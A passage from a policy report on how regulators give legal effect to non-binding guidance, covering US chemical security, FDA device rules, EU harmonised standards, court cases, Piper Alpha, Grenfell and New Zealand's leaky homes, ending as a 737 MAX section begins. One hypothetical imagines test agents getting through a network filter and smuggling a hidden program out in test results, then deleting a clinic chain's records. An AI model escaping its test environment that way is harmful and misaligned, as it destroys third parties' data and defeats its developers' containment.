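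In 2014 Congress added a faster route for sites in the two lower-risk tiers and told DHS to publish guidance listing specific measures sufficient to meet the standards. DHS called this "prescriptive guidance", although sites could choose whether to use it. The owner certified the plan under penalty of perjury and explained how any material deviation from the guidance still met the standards. DHS could disapprove the plan only if it was deficient on its face, and had 100 days to notify the owner. If a later inspection showed that the measures were insufficient because the owner had omitted or misrepresented something, DHS could require additional measures.

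GAO reported in 2017 that only two of about 2,500 eligible sites had used this route, even though it gave owners a clear list, quick approval and a way to deviate without asking first. Many sites had already submitted plans when it opened, so the low take-up doesn't prove that companies disliked specific guidance.

### What auditors found

Early in the programme, DHS could not review plans fast enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2012), no site had completed the process five years after the regulations came out. Likely causes included the amount of detail required from sites, weak management and a shortage of inspectors. In April 2013 GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take seven to nine years. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014) reports that DHS had approved 1,060 plans by September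 2014, covering about 27% of regulated sites.

DHS then sped up its reviews, which officials credited to a more efficient process, updated guidance and a new case-management system. In 2015 GAO estimated that the roughly 900 remaining plans would take 9 to 12 months. DHS later cleared the backlog without Congress having to replace the performance standards with a list of compulsory measures.

DHS's approval of a plan did not guarantee that the site would carry it out. By July 2015 DHS had done compliance inspections at only 83 of the 1,727 sites with approved plans, and GAO found that nearly half of those inspected were not fully complying. DHS also had no documented procedures for dealing with such sites. By May 2018 it had done 3,553 compliance inspections, but GAO found that the way DHS measured success did not capture how much the verified security measures had reduced a site's vulnerability.

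The guidance also became outdated. DHS said in 2009 that it was likely to update the document periodically, but a later GAO audit, which HSToday covered, found that key aspects of the cybersecurity guidance had not changed in more than ten years. Mitch and colleagues add that some sites no longer found the material relevant.

The RAND study compares the chemical programme with security rules for nuclear plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and draws on 17 interviews with experts. One security manager preferred prescriptive rules because they were easier to understand and comply with. Other interviewees found them too rigid, and one expert warned that firms may treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Flexible requirements suited industries with varied sites, but small firms struggled to write their own risk assessments, and regulators needed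 time and skill to review them.

A third way to economise, letting firms vouch for themselves, worked badly. Mitch and colleagues report that US health regulators at first relied mainly on self-assessment, and found widespread non-compliance when they began auditing. Defence contractors were also allowed to attest to their own compliance, and audits found basics such as multifactor authentication missing. For developers of high-risk AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-enforced option that combines prescriptive and outcome-based requirements with inspections and independent attempts to break in. They don't claim that this mix is proven, because there was too little public data on security performance to establish which type of requirement works best.

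The chemical programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it. CISA could no longer require sites to submit plans, inspect sites against those plans, or check workers for terrorist ties. Mitch and colleagues reported in 2025 that CISA still could not enforce the standards that the 2009 guidance explains how to meet. Sites may keep their fences and guards, and CISA offers voluntary help.

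### Guidance and recognised standards for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its final guidance documents. A manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance doesn't legally bind the FDA either, but FDA staff may depart from it only with an appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. A manufacturer that follows the guidance can therefore reasonably expect reviewers to accept its approach, but it has no right to approval and has less protection than a firm has under EASA's AMC.

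FDA guidance can be very specific. For home blood glucose meters, the FDA recommends a study with at least 350 users, in which 95% of the readings fall within 15% of a laboratory result and 99% within 20%. A company could propose a smaller study, but it would have to convince the FDA that the results were just as informative.

For some moderate-risk devices, the FDA has issued guidance as a *special control*, which means that a manufacturer must address the safety issues the document identifies. The manufacturer may follow the document's recommendations or use other means that give equivalent assurance.

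The FDA also recognises technical standards from outside bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission. A manufacturer can submit a *declaration of conformity*, a formal statement that its device meets a recognised standard. The FDA can usually accept the declaration in place of the full test data for that standard. The manufacturer must keep the data, and the FDA may still ask for it. Falsifying a declaration is illegal.

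A company that makes a drug-delivery pump can declare that the pump meets the FDA-recognised standard for electrical safety, which spares it from justifying its choice of tests at length. The declaration covers only what the standard covers, so the company would need other evidence that the pump delivers the correct dose. It could also prove electrical safety without using the standard. Sometimes the FDA recognises only part of a standard, so that it can use the sections it trusts without endorsing the rest.

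### Approving software changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves through retraining, because each new version might need its own submission. In December 2022 Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans*, which let the FDA review certain future changes when it reviews the device.

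In its guidance for AI-enabled software, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of a stroke in brain scans, and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from that scanner. The plan would specify how the company will collect the images, which separate images it will test the software on, and how many strokes the new version must detect. If the new version misses the target, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to start selling the software for detecting brain tumours, because that is a different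 use.

The FDA's advice on how to write a plan is non-binding, but an authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may do without a new review, much as an approved security plan bound a chemical site. Because the FDA approves the planned changes in advance, the manufacturer can make them quickly, provided that it can predict each change and define a convincing test for it. Unexpected changes still go through the ordinary process.

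### How the fields compare

| Field | Who writes the guidance | What following it earns | Who judges alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | EASA, sometimes adopting industry standards | The authority must accept that the firm complies with the corresponding rule | The national authority, or EASA for firms it oversees and for software methods |
| US aviation | FAA, sometimes recognising industry standards | Acceptance of the method, though the FAA may ask for more evidence if it learns of a problem | FAA |
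| US nuclear | NRC, often endorsing industry documents | The firm need not prove that the method satisfies the regulations | NRC |
| UK nuclear | ONR, for its own inspectors | A better idea of what inspectors will look for, but no presumption of compliance | ONR, which assesses each operator's safety case |
| US chemical security, until 2023 | DHS | No promise of approval under the general guidance; near-automatic approval under the faster route for lower-risk sites | DHS; under the faster route, the owner certified the plan and DHS could check it later |
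| US medical devices | FDA for guidance; outside bodies for recognised standards | A reasonable expectation of acceptance; a declaration of conformity can also replace some test data | FDA |

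## How much legal weight can non-binding guidance carry?

A firm gets more legal benefit from following EASA's AMC than a chemical site got from following DHS's general guidance, because legislatures and regulators give different guidance different legal effects. Those effects can help firms that follow the guidance, make things harder for firms that don't, or both.

### Five legal effects, from weakest to strongest

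Plain advice has no legal effect of its own. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a paper on how factories and power stations should monitor their air pollution. The law firm Honigman quotes EPA's disclaimer that its policies were "intended solely as guidance" and that nobody could rely on them to create enforceable rights. A company can learn from such advice what the agency thinks, but can't hold the agency to it. If the company ignores the advice, the agency must still prove that the company broke a regulation. EPA did not treat this paper as mere advice, which led to a court case discussed below.

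Guidance carries a little more weight if a court may consider it. Ireland has such a rule for workplace safety, reprinted in Better Regulation's *Use of codes of practice in criminal proceedings* (2005). When an employer is tried for breaching a safety duty, the court can admit an official code of practice as evidence if the code appears to give practical guidance on that duty. An employer that followed the code can cite it to argue that its precautions were good enough. An employer that didn't follow it has no formal burden of proof, but will probably want to explain its own method, since the court may count the departure against it.

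Great Britain goes further by reversing the burden of proof. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, failing to follow an *Approved Code of Practice* is not an offence in itself. But if an employer is prosecuted for breaching a duty and is shown not to have followed a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach as proved on that point unless the employer complied in some other way. For example, if a code recommends checking the guard on a cutting machine weekly and the employer checked it monthly, the employer would have to show that it met its duty by other means, such as a sensor that stops the machine whenever the guard comes loose. It would normally need to show only that this was more likely than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required of prosecutors.

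Section 17 makes departing from the code harder to defend, but it doesn't provide that an employer who follows the code has complied. A prosecutor would probably struggle to convict such an employer, but that is a practical advantage, not a legal right. The reversed burden of proof also applies only in criminal trials, so an injured worker who sues for compensation can't rely on it.

EU product law gives firms that follow a published method the right to be presumed compliant. As the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains, the EU's approach since 1985 has been to put only essential requirements into law and leave the technical details to private standards bodies. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives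 a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that a product meeting the standard also meets the essential requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer that uses another method must produce its own evidence. For example, a toy maker that designs its own test for loose parts would have to show that toys passing the test are safe for children.

Ohio went further still in 2018 by creating a safe harbour for businesses that suffer a data breach. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an *affirmative defence* against certain lawsuits if it had a suitable cybersecurity programme. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true, but the defendant must prove that it qualifies.

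To qualify, the business must have and follow a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include several from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and, for some regulated businesses, the security rules they already have to follow. A small shop can do less than a hospital chain, because the law takes account of factors such as a business's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. When a new version of a framework comes out, the business has a year to conform to it.

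A business without such a programme loses only the defence. Its customers still have to prove their case in the ordinary way. Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure*, a law firm's commentary, describes the act as "a voluntary law" because it creates an incentive and not a duty. Even for businesses that qualify, the defence covers tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) but not claims for breach of contract or penalties from a regulator.

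### One accident under each of the five

Suppose a law requires AI developers to take adequate measures to prevent agents from accessing other people's computers during testing. The official guidance recommends testing on a network with no internet connection. One developer instead uses a connected network with a filter that blocks all but a few trusted websites. During a test, the agent finds a flaw in the filter and deletes a clinic chain's records, costing the chain $2 million. The regulator prosecutes the developer, and the clinics sue it for negligence.

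A second developer follows the guidance and disconnects its network, but its agent hides a program in the test results. An employee copies the results to an office computer, which the guidance allows, and the program does the same damage to the same clinics. The table shows how the two developers would fare under each of the five effects the legislature could give the guidance, based on the laws above.

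| Legal effect | Developer that used a filter | Developer that disconnected its network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | The regulator must prove that the filter was inadequate, and the clinics must prove negligence | The same burdens apply, and following the guidance is no defence |
| Guidance a court may consider | The same burdens apply, but the prosecutor can point out that the guidance recommended disconnection | The same burdens apply, but the developer can point out that it did what the guidance recommended |
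| Reversed burden of proof | The developer is guilty unless it shows that the filter was adequate; the clinics must still prove negligence | The regulator and the clinics must prove their cases in the ordinary way |
| Presumption of conformity | The developer must produce its own evidence that the filter was adequate | The regulator must assume that the developer complied unless it can show otherwise; the clinics can still sue |
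| Safe harbour | The developer has no special defence, but the clinics must still prove negligence | The clinics lose even if they can prove negligence; the regulator can still prosecute |

The developer with the filter fares worst under the reversed burden, because it has to persuade a court that the filter was adequate after the filter has failed. It could still succeed, because the law requires only adequate measures. It could show, for instance, that a team of outside experts had spent a month trying to get through the filter without success. The presumption of conformity requires much the same evidence, but the developer should have it ready before anything goes wrong. Under the safe harbour, the developer is no worse off than under plain advice.

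The developer that disconnected its network benefits most from the presumption of conformity if the regulator brings the case, and from the safe harbour if the clinics do. The ranking from weakest to strongest is therefore only approximate. The clinics do worst under the safe harbour, where they bear the whole $2 million loss even though a gap in the guidance contributed to it.

### How optional guidance comes to bind in practice

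Firms often follow guidance that has almost no formal legal effect. To find out why, Parrillo interviewed 135 people about US federal agencies between September 2016 and July 2017 for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). About a quarter of them worked for agencies, nearly half for industry, and most of the rest for campaign groups and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former officials. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, with extra attention to EPA and the FDA.

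Parrillo found interviewees by starting with well-connected people at a federal body that advises agencies on procedure and asking each of them for more names. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, thought informal interviews suited a subject as informal as guidance. But people recommended by other insiders are not a random sample, so the study is good evidence of why firms follow guidance but much weaker evidence of how many do.

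Parrillo found four sources of pressure on firms to follow guidance. The first is the need for advance approval. A drug company loses sales every month it waits for the FDA to approve a product, so it will usually do what the FDA seems to want rather than argue that the guidance is optional. The second is constant supervision. A supervised firm is almost certain to break some rule eventually if the rules are complex, and it wants the regulator to trust it when that happens. The third comes from inside the company, because compliance officers tend to have backgrounds and career incentives that favour good relations with regulators. The fourth is the risk of enforcement, which depends on how likely the agency is to detect a departure from the guidance, how much the proceedings would cost even if the firm won, how likely the firm is to lose, and how large the penalty would be.

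These pressures vary a lot between fields. Interviewees thought that firms were less likely to follow guidance on workplace safety, apart from the largest employers. A small workshop doesn't need a safety permit to open and may never meet an inspector. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence, sees inspectors all the time, and may have committed itself to particular guides. A frontier developer that needed approval before each release would be closer to the nuclear operator than to the workshop.

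The pressure matters less if the agency readily approves departures, but Parrillo found that agencies are sometimes inflexible. Robert Anthony, a law professor, had argued in an influential 1992 article that agencies often intended to bind firms through guidance while pretending otherwise. Parrillo thinks bad faith is rarely the explanation. If EPA lets one refinery use a cheaper method, its competitors will complain or ask for the same treatment, and journalists and members of Congress may suspect favouritism. Each request also takes staff time to evaluate, and often needs the signature of a busy senior official. Firms may hesitate to appeal over an inspector's head when they have to keep working with that inspector.

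Sometimes, however, officials refuse to allow departures from guidance simply because they are convinced it is right. Parrillo considers this the most troubling reason. If an agency doesn't intend to reconsider a policy, it should adopt the policy as a regulation, through the procedures that protect the public.

His main remedy is "principled flexibility", under which an agency explains each departure in writing, makes the explanation public, and allows the same departure in similar cases from then on. This answers the charge of favouritism and makes it easier to predict what the agency will accept. EASA does part of this when it turns an approved alternative into a new AMC.

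Principled flexibility takes a lot of resources, so Parrillo advises agencies to prioritize documents that firms feel strong pressure to follow and those that officials are reluctant to question. Training officials on the difference between rules and guidance also helps, particularly if the trainers work closely with decision-makers. Removing the underlying pressures would require much larger changes. Abolishing advance approval, for example, would mean giving up a large part of health, safety and environmental regulation.

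### Where US courts draw the line

US agencies can issue guidance much more easily than regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a draft of a binding regulation and consider public comments, a process called *notice and comment*. The Act exempts *policy statements*, in which an agency describes how it plans to use its discretion, and *interpretive rules*, in which it explains how it reads existing law. Courts can set aside a document that an agency calls guidance but treats as a binding regulation, because the agency has skipped the required procedure.

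EPA's 1998 monitoring paper was at issue in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), a leading decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. A 1992 EPA regulation required air-pollution permits to include periodic monitoring if existing standards did not already require it. The 1998 paper went further and told state authorities to check whether the monitoring in existing standards was good enough. Power companies and trade associations objected that this would let officials rewrite the standards one permit at a time. EPA replied that the court could not review the paper because it was not binding.

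The judges disagreed, explaining that guidance can be "for all practical purposes 'binding'" even if it isn't formally law. Signs of this are an agency treating the document as controlling in the field, basing enforcement on it, or leading companies and state authorities to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. EPA conceded that its position on the disputed point was settled, and the judges concluded that its field officials were bound to apply it. According to Honigman, the judges dismissed the disclaimer as "boilerplate". ELR's case summary, *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), reports that the court set the guidance aside because it had broadened the 1992 regulation.

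This test concerns how agencies act, but judges tend to focus on the wording of the guidance. Parrillo observes that most cases depend on whether a document uses mandatory words such as "shall". He found only one appeal decision that clearly relied on rigid enforcement alone. Lawyers at EPA and the FDA have learned to keep mandatory language out of guidance, so an agency that writes "may" and then enforces the document strictly runs a fairly small legal risk. The law is also unsettled. In a 2020 case about another EPA document, the D.C. Circuit called the question of when courts can review an agency's action "seemingly labyrinthine".

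In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency can change an interpretive rule, a form of guidance, without notice and comment, because it doesn't need notice and comment to issue one. The Department of Labor had advised in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It took the opposite view in 2006, after issuing new regulations, and changed its position again in 2010. The D.C. Circuit's case law required notice and comment before an agency significantly revised an interpretive rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), all nine justices voted to reject that requirement.

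The ruling lets regulators update guidance quickly, which is useful where technology moves fast. But the Court added that this convenience has a drawback, because interpretive rules do not have the force of law. Some justices doubted that this limit restrained agencies enough. *Administrative Law Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that three concurring opinions raised the danger of agencies serving their own interests. At the time, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of its own regulation, so an agency could write a vague regulation and later fill in the details through guidance that courts would defer to. The Supreme Court narrowed this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

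US law also limits how much an agency can promise to firms that follow its guidance. Parrillo explains that the people a regulation protects, such as a factory's neighbours, can ask the D.C. Circuit to strike down guidance that commits the agency too rigidly to lenient treatment. A US agency that tried to copy EASA's AMC without notice and comment could face this objection. That may be one reason the FAA reserves the right to ask for more evidence from an applicant that has followed its circular. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing the legal effect into a statute, as Ohio did.

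### Harmonised standards as part of EU law

European courts have faced a similar question about documents that private bodies write. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, James Elliott Construction had laid the floors of a Dublin youth centre on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, the building became unusable, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water, and that its sulphur content did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard and how far the standard controlled a dispute between two companies.

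The Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Court gave two reasons. The standard's contents determine whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and the Commission had controlled the process by ordering the standard, defining its scope, monitoring the work and publishing the reference that gave it legal effect. Manufacturers could prove in other ways that their products met the essential requirements, but in the Court's view this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

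The Court also limited those effects. The presumption was meant to let construction products circulate freely in the EU, so an Irish judge deciding a contract dispute didn't have to presume that the rock was fit for its purpose, or use the standard's test method to find out. A seller can therefore follow a harmonised standard to get a product onto the market and still be liable to a customer whose building cracks.

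A second judgment supported free public access to such standards. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards related to toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. BEAMA's *European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards* (2024), a notice from a British trade association, says the Court held that the four standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in free access. BEAMA expects the same reasoning to apply to every harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal.

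Lawyers disagree about how far these judgments reach. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that in *James Elliott* the Court called the standard part of EU law only to establish that it could answer the Irish court's question. This narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the 2024 judgment, which concerned public access to documents, not the Court's power to answer questions from national judges.

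Harmonised standards are still voluntary because a manufacturer may ignore them and prove conformity in another way, but they are no longer just private technical advice. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, recall that people had considered the standards' non-binding nature self-evident three years earlier, and expect the Court to take a more active part in interpreting standards and checking their legality. EU legislation had already recognised that optional documents can be compulsory in practice. A directive that the Court quoted in *James Elliott* counts national laws as "de facto technical regulations" when they give firms a presumption of conformity for following a technical specification.

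### Why give guidance a strong effect?

Following guidance costs money, and firms have less reason to do it if they get nothing in return. This is a drawback of responding to these problems by keeping the legal effect of guidance as weak as possible. Ohio's legislature created its defence to give organisations "a legal incentive" to implement written cybersecurity programmes, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a law firm's summary. A predictable effect can also protect firms from arbitrary treatment. Parrillo found that companies often want agencies to apply guidance consistently, so that their competitors don't get special favours.

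Firms may not use guidance even if it has a strong legal effect. Hardly any chemical sites took the faster route to approval, for example. The advantage has to be worth more to the firm than the cost of changing what it already does.

Strong legal effect is easier to justify when it rewards firms for following guidance without penalising those that depart from it. Ohio's defence works this way, so a company with an unusual but effective security system is no worse off than it would be without the defence. Section 17 puts firms that depart from guidance at a disadvantage, which may discourage them from trying a better method. The EU's presumption falls between the two, because a manufacturer that departs must assemble its own proof of conformity but would have needed some proof anyway.

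The main drawback of giving guidance strong legal effect is that errors in it become more harmful. A company with a complete defence has less reason to fix a weakness that the guidance overlooks, and its victims may have nobody to sue. Safe harbours for AI developers, which some US proposals include, would carry the same risk. Ohio tries to limit this risk by requiring businesses to adopt each revision of a framework within a year, but the deadline doesn't help if the publisher doesn't revise the framework.

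## Has this structure kept people safe?

The best-documented success for goals with guidance comes from the North Sea, where Britain adopted them in the 1990s after a disaster under more prescriptive rules. The estimated risk to offshore workers then fell, though several other things changed at the same time. Goals with guidance also applied to the walls of Grenfell Tower, New Zealand's leaky homes and the Boeing 737 MAX, and in each case regulators approved designs that did not achieve the goal.

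### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started fires that killed 167 men. Vielvoye (1990), who covered the official inquiry for the Oil & Gas Journal, explains that night-shift workers had tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line. The platform's permit system should have warned them, but it had not worked properly for some time.

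Britain had already tried two other ways of regulating offshore safety. In *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, Paterson (2011) recounts that in the 1960s the minister told oil companies to follow an industry code. The code had no statutory force, and the minister could apparently enforce it only by revoking a company's licence. After a drilling rig sank in 1965, killing 13 people, Parliament authorised detailed regulations instead. Officials took about eight years to write them all. The rules on controlling wells came last, in 1980, when some of the largest platforms were already producing oil.

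Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. He thought that prescriptive rules encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance rather than on the dangers of their own platforms, and dealt poorly with risks that arise when components interact. He wanted the main regulations to set objectives and guidance notes to give non-mandatory advice. The operator of each installation would have to submit a safety case, which the regulator would have to accept before the installation could operate.

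Vielvoye reports that Cullen still favoured prescribing detailed measures in some areas. Cullen also found that people interpreted the existing guidance notes in ways that discouraged alternatives, so he knew that optional guidance could come to be treated as mandatory.

Cullen criticised the regulator just as severely. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1988, a month before the explosion, and missed deficiencies that he considered obvious. The department also issued oil licences, which gave it a possible conflict of interest. As well as changing the rules, the government followed Cullen's recommendation to move offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated other workplaces.

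### The offshore record since 1988

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compares the estimated risk on 13 installations before and after the work proposed in their safety cases. The total expected number of deaths falls from 4 to 1.19 a year, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms account for 82% of the reduction, so the work on the other ten prevents only about half an expected death a year in total.

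These figures are estimates from the companies' own risk models, not counts of deaths, and they assume that the companies would complete the planned work. HSE also warns that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Companies had begun improving their platforms straight after the disaster, partly for commercial reasons and partly because of other new laws. Of 21 companies in a survey for HSE, nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Since Cullen had proposed safety cases, some of those companies may have been preparing for the regulations before they existed.

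The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers generally supported them but complained about paperwork. They most often feared a drift back towards prescription, mainly through the supporting fire and emergency regulations, which had their own Approved Code of Practice. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned questionnaires, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. But nearly one in four thought safety cases were instructions from HSE, the opposite of what Cullen had intended.

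No accident on a British offshore installation has since killed anywhere near 167 people. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters are rare. Britain passed its offshore licensing law in 1964 and had one disaster of that size in the next 24 years. If disasters had continued to occur at random at the same average rate, the chance of having none between 1988 and 2026 would still have been about one in five. Rare disasters also make ordinary fatality statistics hard to interpret. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, a critique of the early regime, notes that a few major disasters had pushed up the North Sea's figures, while performance in normal times was good.

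Later inspections were less encouraging. HSE grew concerned about the condition of offshore equipment in the early 2000s and examined about 100 installations. According to Paterson, it found that maintenance varied widely, even between installations run by the same company, and that companies had trouble tracking which equipment was defective or overdue for attention. The main structures were in reasonable condition, but some pipes and valves were deteriorating, even though the regime expected operators to keep their safety cases up to date. Paterson concludes that the approach is sound but needs improvement. Woolfson is much more critical, arguing in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms* that the industry exploited the idea of "modern goal-setting" to keep its discretion and resist any regulation with specific targets.

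### Studies of rules that require planning

Factory pollution is easier to study than offshore disasters because thousands of plants report their releases every year. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined laws in 14 US states that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear found that plants subject to these laws reduced their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution.

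Comparing states this way removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a national recession. It can't fully rule out other differences between the 14 states and the rest, such as residents who were already putting more pressure on polluters.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a broader study of state pollution-prevention programmes, estimates that the programmes lowered the average plant's annual toxic releases by 11–15%. It also identifies a weakness in all research of this kind. Because plants report their own releases, closer monitoring by a regulator can raise or lower the reported figure even if pollution stays the same.

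Compulsory planning seems to work better than voluntary planning. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) cites a review by Coglianese and Nash, who concluded that mandatory rules appeared to have "the clearest and strongest effects", but adds that there was little empirical evidence.

These studies compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not, so they don't show that planning rules work better than prescriptive ones. They also don't test whether official guidance improves the plans. Toxic releases are routine and measurable, whereas a regulator of catastrophic risks may wait decades for a single event. Coglianese and Lazer expected management rules to have the greatest advantage where firms differ from one another and the regulator cannot easily measure results. Many catastrophic risks fit that description, but when results are hard to measure,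 it is also hard to verify that the rules work.

Direct comparisons between whole regimes are scarce too. The National Academies examined offshore regulation in the United States, Britain and Norway, and pipeline regulation in the United States and Canada, but did not try to assess which regime was safest. They criticized claims about the different types of regulation as "too often anecdotal".

### Grenfell Tower

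Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in London. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to cladding that the council's housing manager had added in a recent refurbishment, and then up and around the building. The fire killed 72 people.

The law set a goal for external walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. Official guidance, Approved Document B, described how to meet it. On a tall building, the wall's outer surface needed a certain rating in small-scale fire tests. If the building had a storey 18 metres or more above ground level, any insulation in its external walls also had to be of limited combustibility. Alternatively, a developer could show that the complete wall performed well enough in a large-scale fire test. A court could count following the guidance in the developer's favour, but not as conclusive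 proof of compliance.

The panels at Grenfell consisted of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Such panels could achieve the required surface rating despite their dangerous core. After the fire, the government claimed that a passage on insulation and "filler material" had already ruled out such cores, but many people in the industry had not read it that way.

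Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not met the legal requirement. Its final report, in September 2024, criticised Approved Document B as poorly worded and found that many in the industry treated it as a definitive statement of the law. This is a weakness of the structure itself, because checking a panel's rating is much easier than working out how a whole wall will behave in a fire. Designers and inspectors therefore have a strong incentive to check only the rating and assume that the wall will be safe if the panel passes.

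Other failings would have undermined almost any set of rules. The inquiry found that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products performed in fires. The insulation was a combustible foam that did not satisfy the guidance, and nobody had put Grenfell's combination of foam and panels through the large-scale test. The council's building inspectors did not notice, and a prescriptive rule against that foam would have helped only if someone had enforced it.

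The government also failed to revise the guidance after clear warnings. Being able to revise guidance quickly helps little if nobody feels obliged to do it. In a 2001 test the government commissioned, similar panels burned violently, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner urged the government to make Approved Document B clearer, but it had not published a new version by the time of the Grenfell fire.

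The inquiry recommended a single regulator for the construction industry and a review of Approved Document B. It also recommended that each section warn readers that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the law, and that the government draft the guidance conservatively, so that people who follow it can be highly confident that they comply. These last two recommendations are compatible, but they give a builder less certainty than an airline gets from EASA's AMC, which inspectors must accept. The inquiry also proposed adding academics, and people who had not served before, to the bodies that advise on the guidance.

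In its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*, the UK government accepted all the findings and admitted that thousands of people were still living in buildings with combustible cladding. Revising the guidance has been slow. In its original *Implementation timeline for Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations*, the government promised proposals to update Approved Document B in 2026, but its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) moved them to 2027, ten years after the fire. The government acted faster on the specific danger with a prescriptive rule, a 2018 ban on combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England.

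### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced its largely prescriptive local building bylaws with a national performance-based code. One clause required buildings to provide adequate resistance to water from outside, without saying how. The regulator published "acceptable solutions" that councils had to approve. A builder could instead propose an "alternative solution" and show that it met the code.

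Over the next decade builders put up many houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the timber frame, often with small eaves or none. Water entered through cracks and badly sealed joints and could not easily drain or dry out. A 1995 change to a timber standard had also allowed frames to be made of untreated wood, which rotted quickly once wet. In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost was NZ$11.3 billion. The number of homes was very uncertain, ranging from 22,000 to 89,000.

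The alternatives were a large part of the problem. The code let builders innovate, but the system did not require them to prove that their innovations worked. Councils and private certifiers approved claddings on weak evidence, sometimes little more than the manufacturer's literature. Certifiers competed for work from the builders whose houses they checked, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. A proper test would have checked how the wall performed after an ordinary builder had installed it and a joint had failed.

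The published guidance was also at fault. It came to accept untreated timber, so even careful builders who followed it used wood that would rot if it got wet. The leaks took years to appear, and by the time the regulator could see the pattern, thousands more houses had the same defect and some of the builders had gone out of business.

Bad workmanship and poor inspection are weaker evidence on the choice between goals and prescriptive rules, because a builder can leave out a flashing, the strip that keeps water out of a joint, under any code. New Zealand's response suggests that the goal was not the main problem. The country kept the performance-based code but replaced the regulator, ended the old system of private certification and required councils to become accredited. New guidance from 2004 included a risk score for each wall and called for a drained cavity behind the cladding in riskier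 designs.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aeroplanes crashed, killing 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On each flight, a single faulty sensor set it off repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't write aviation rules, examined how Boeing had assessed this danger in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

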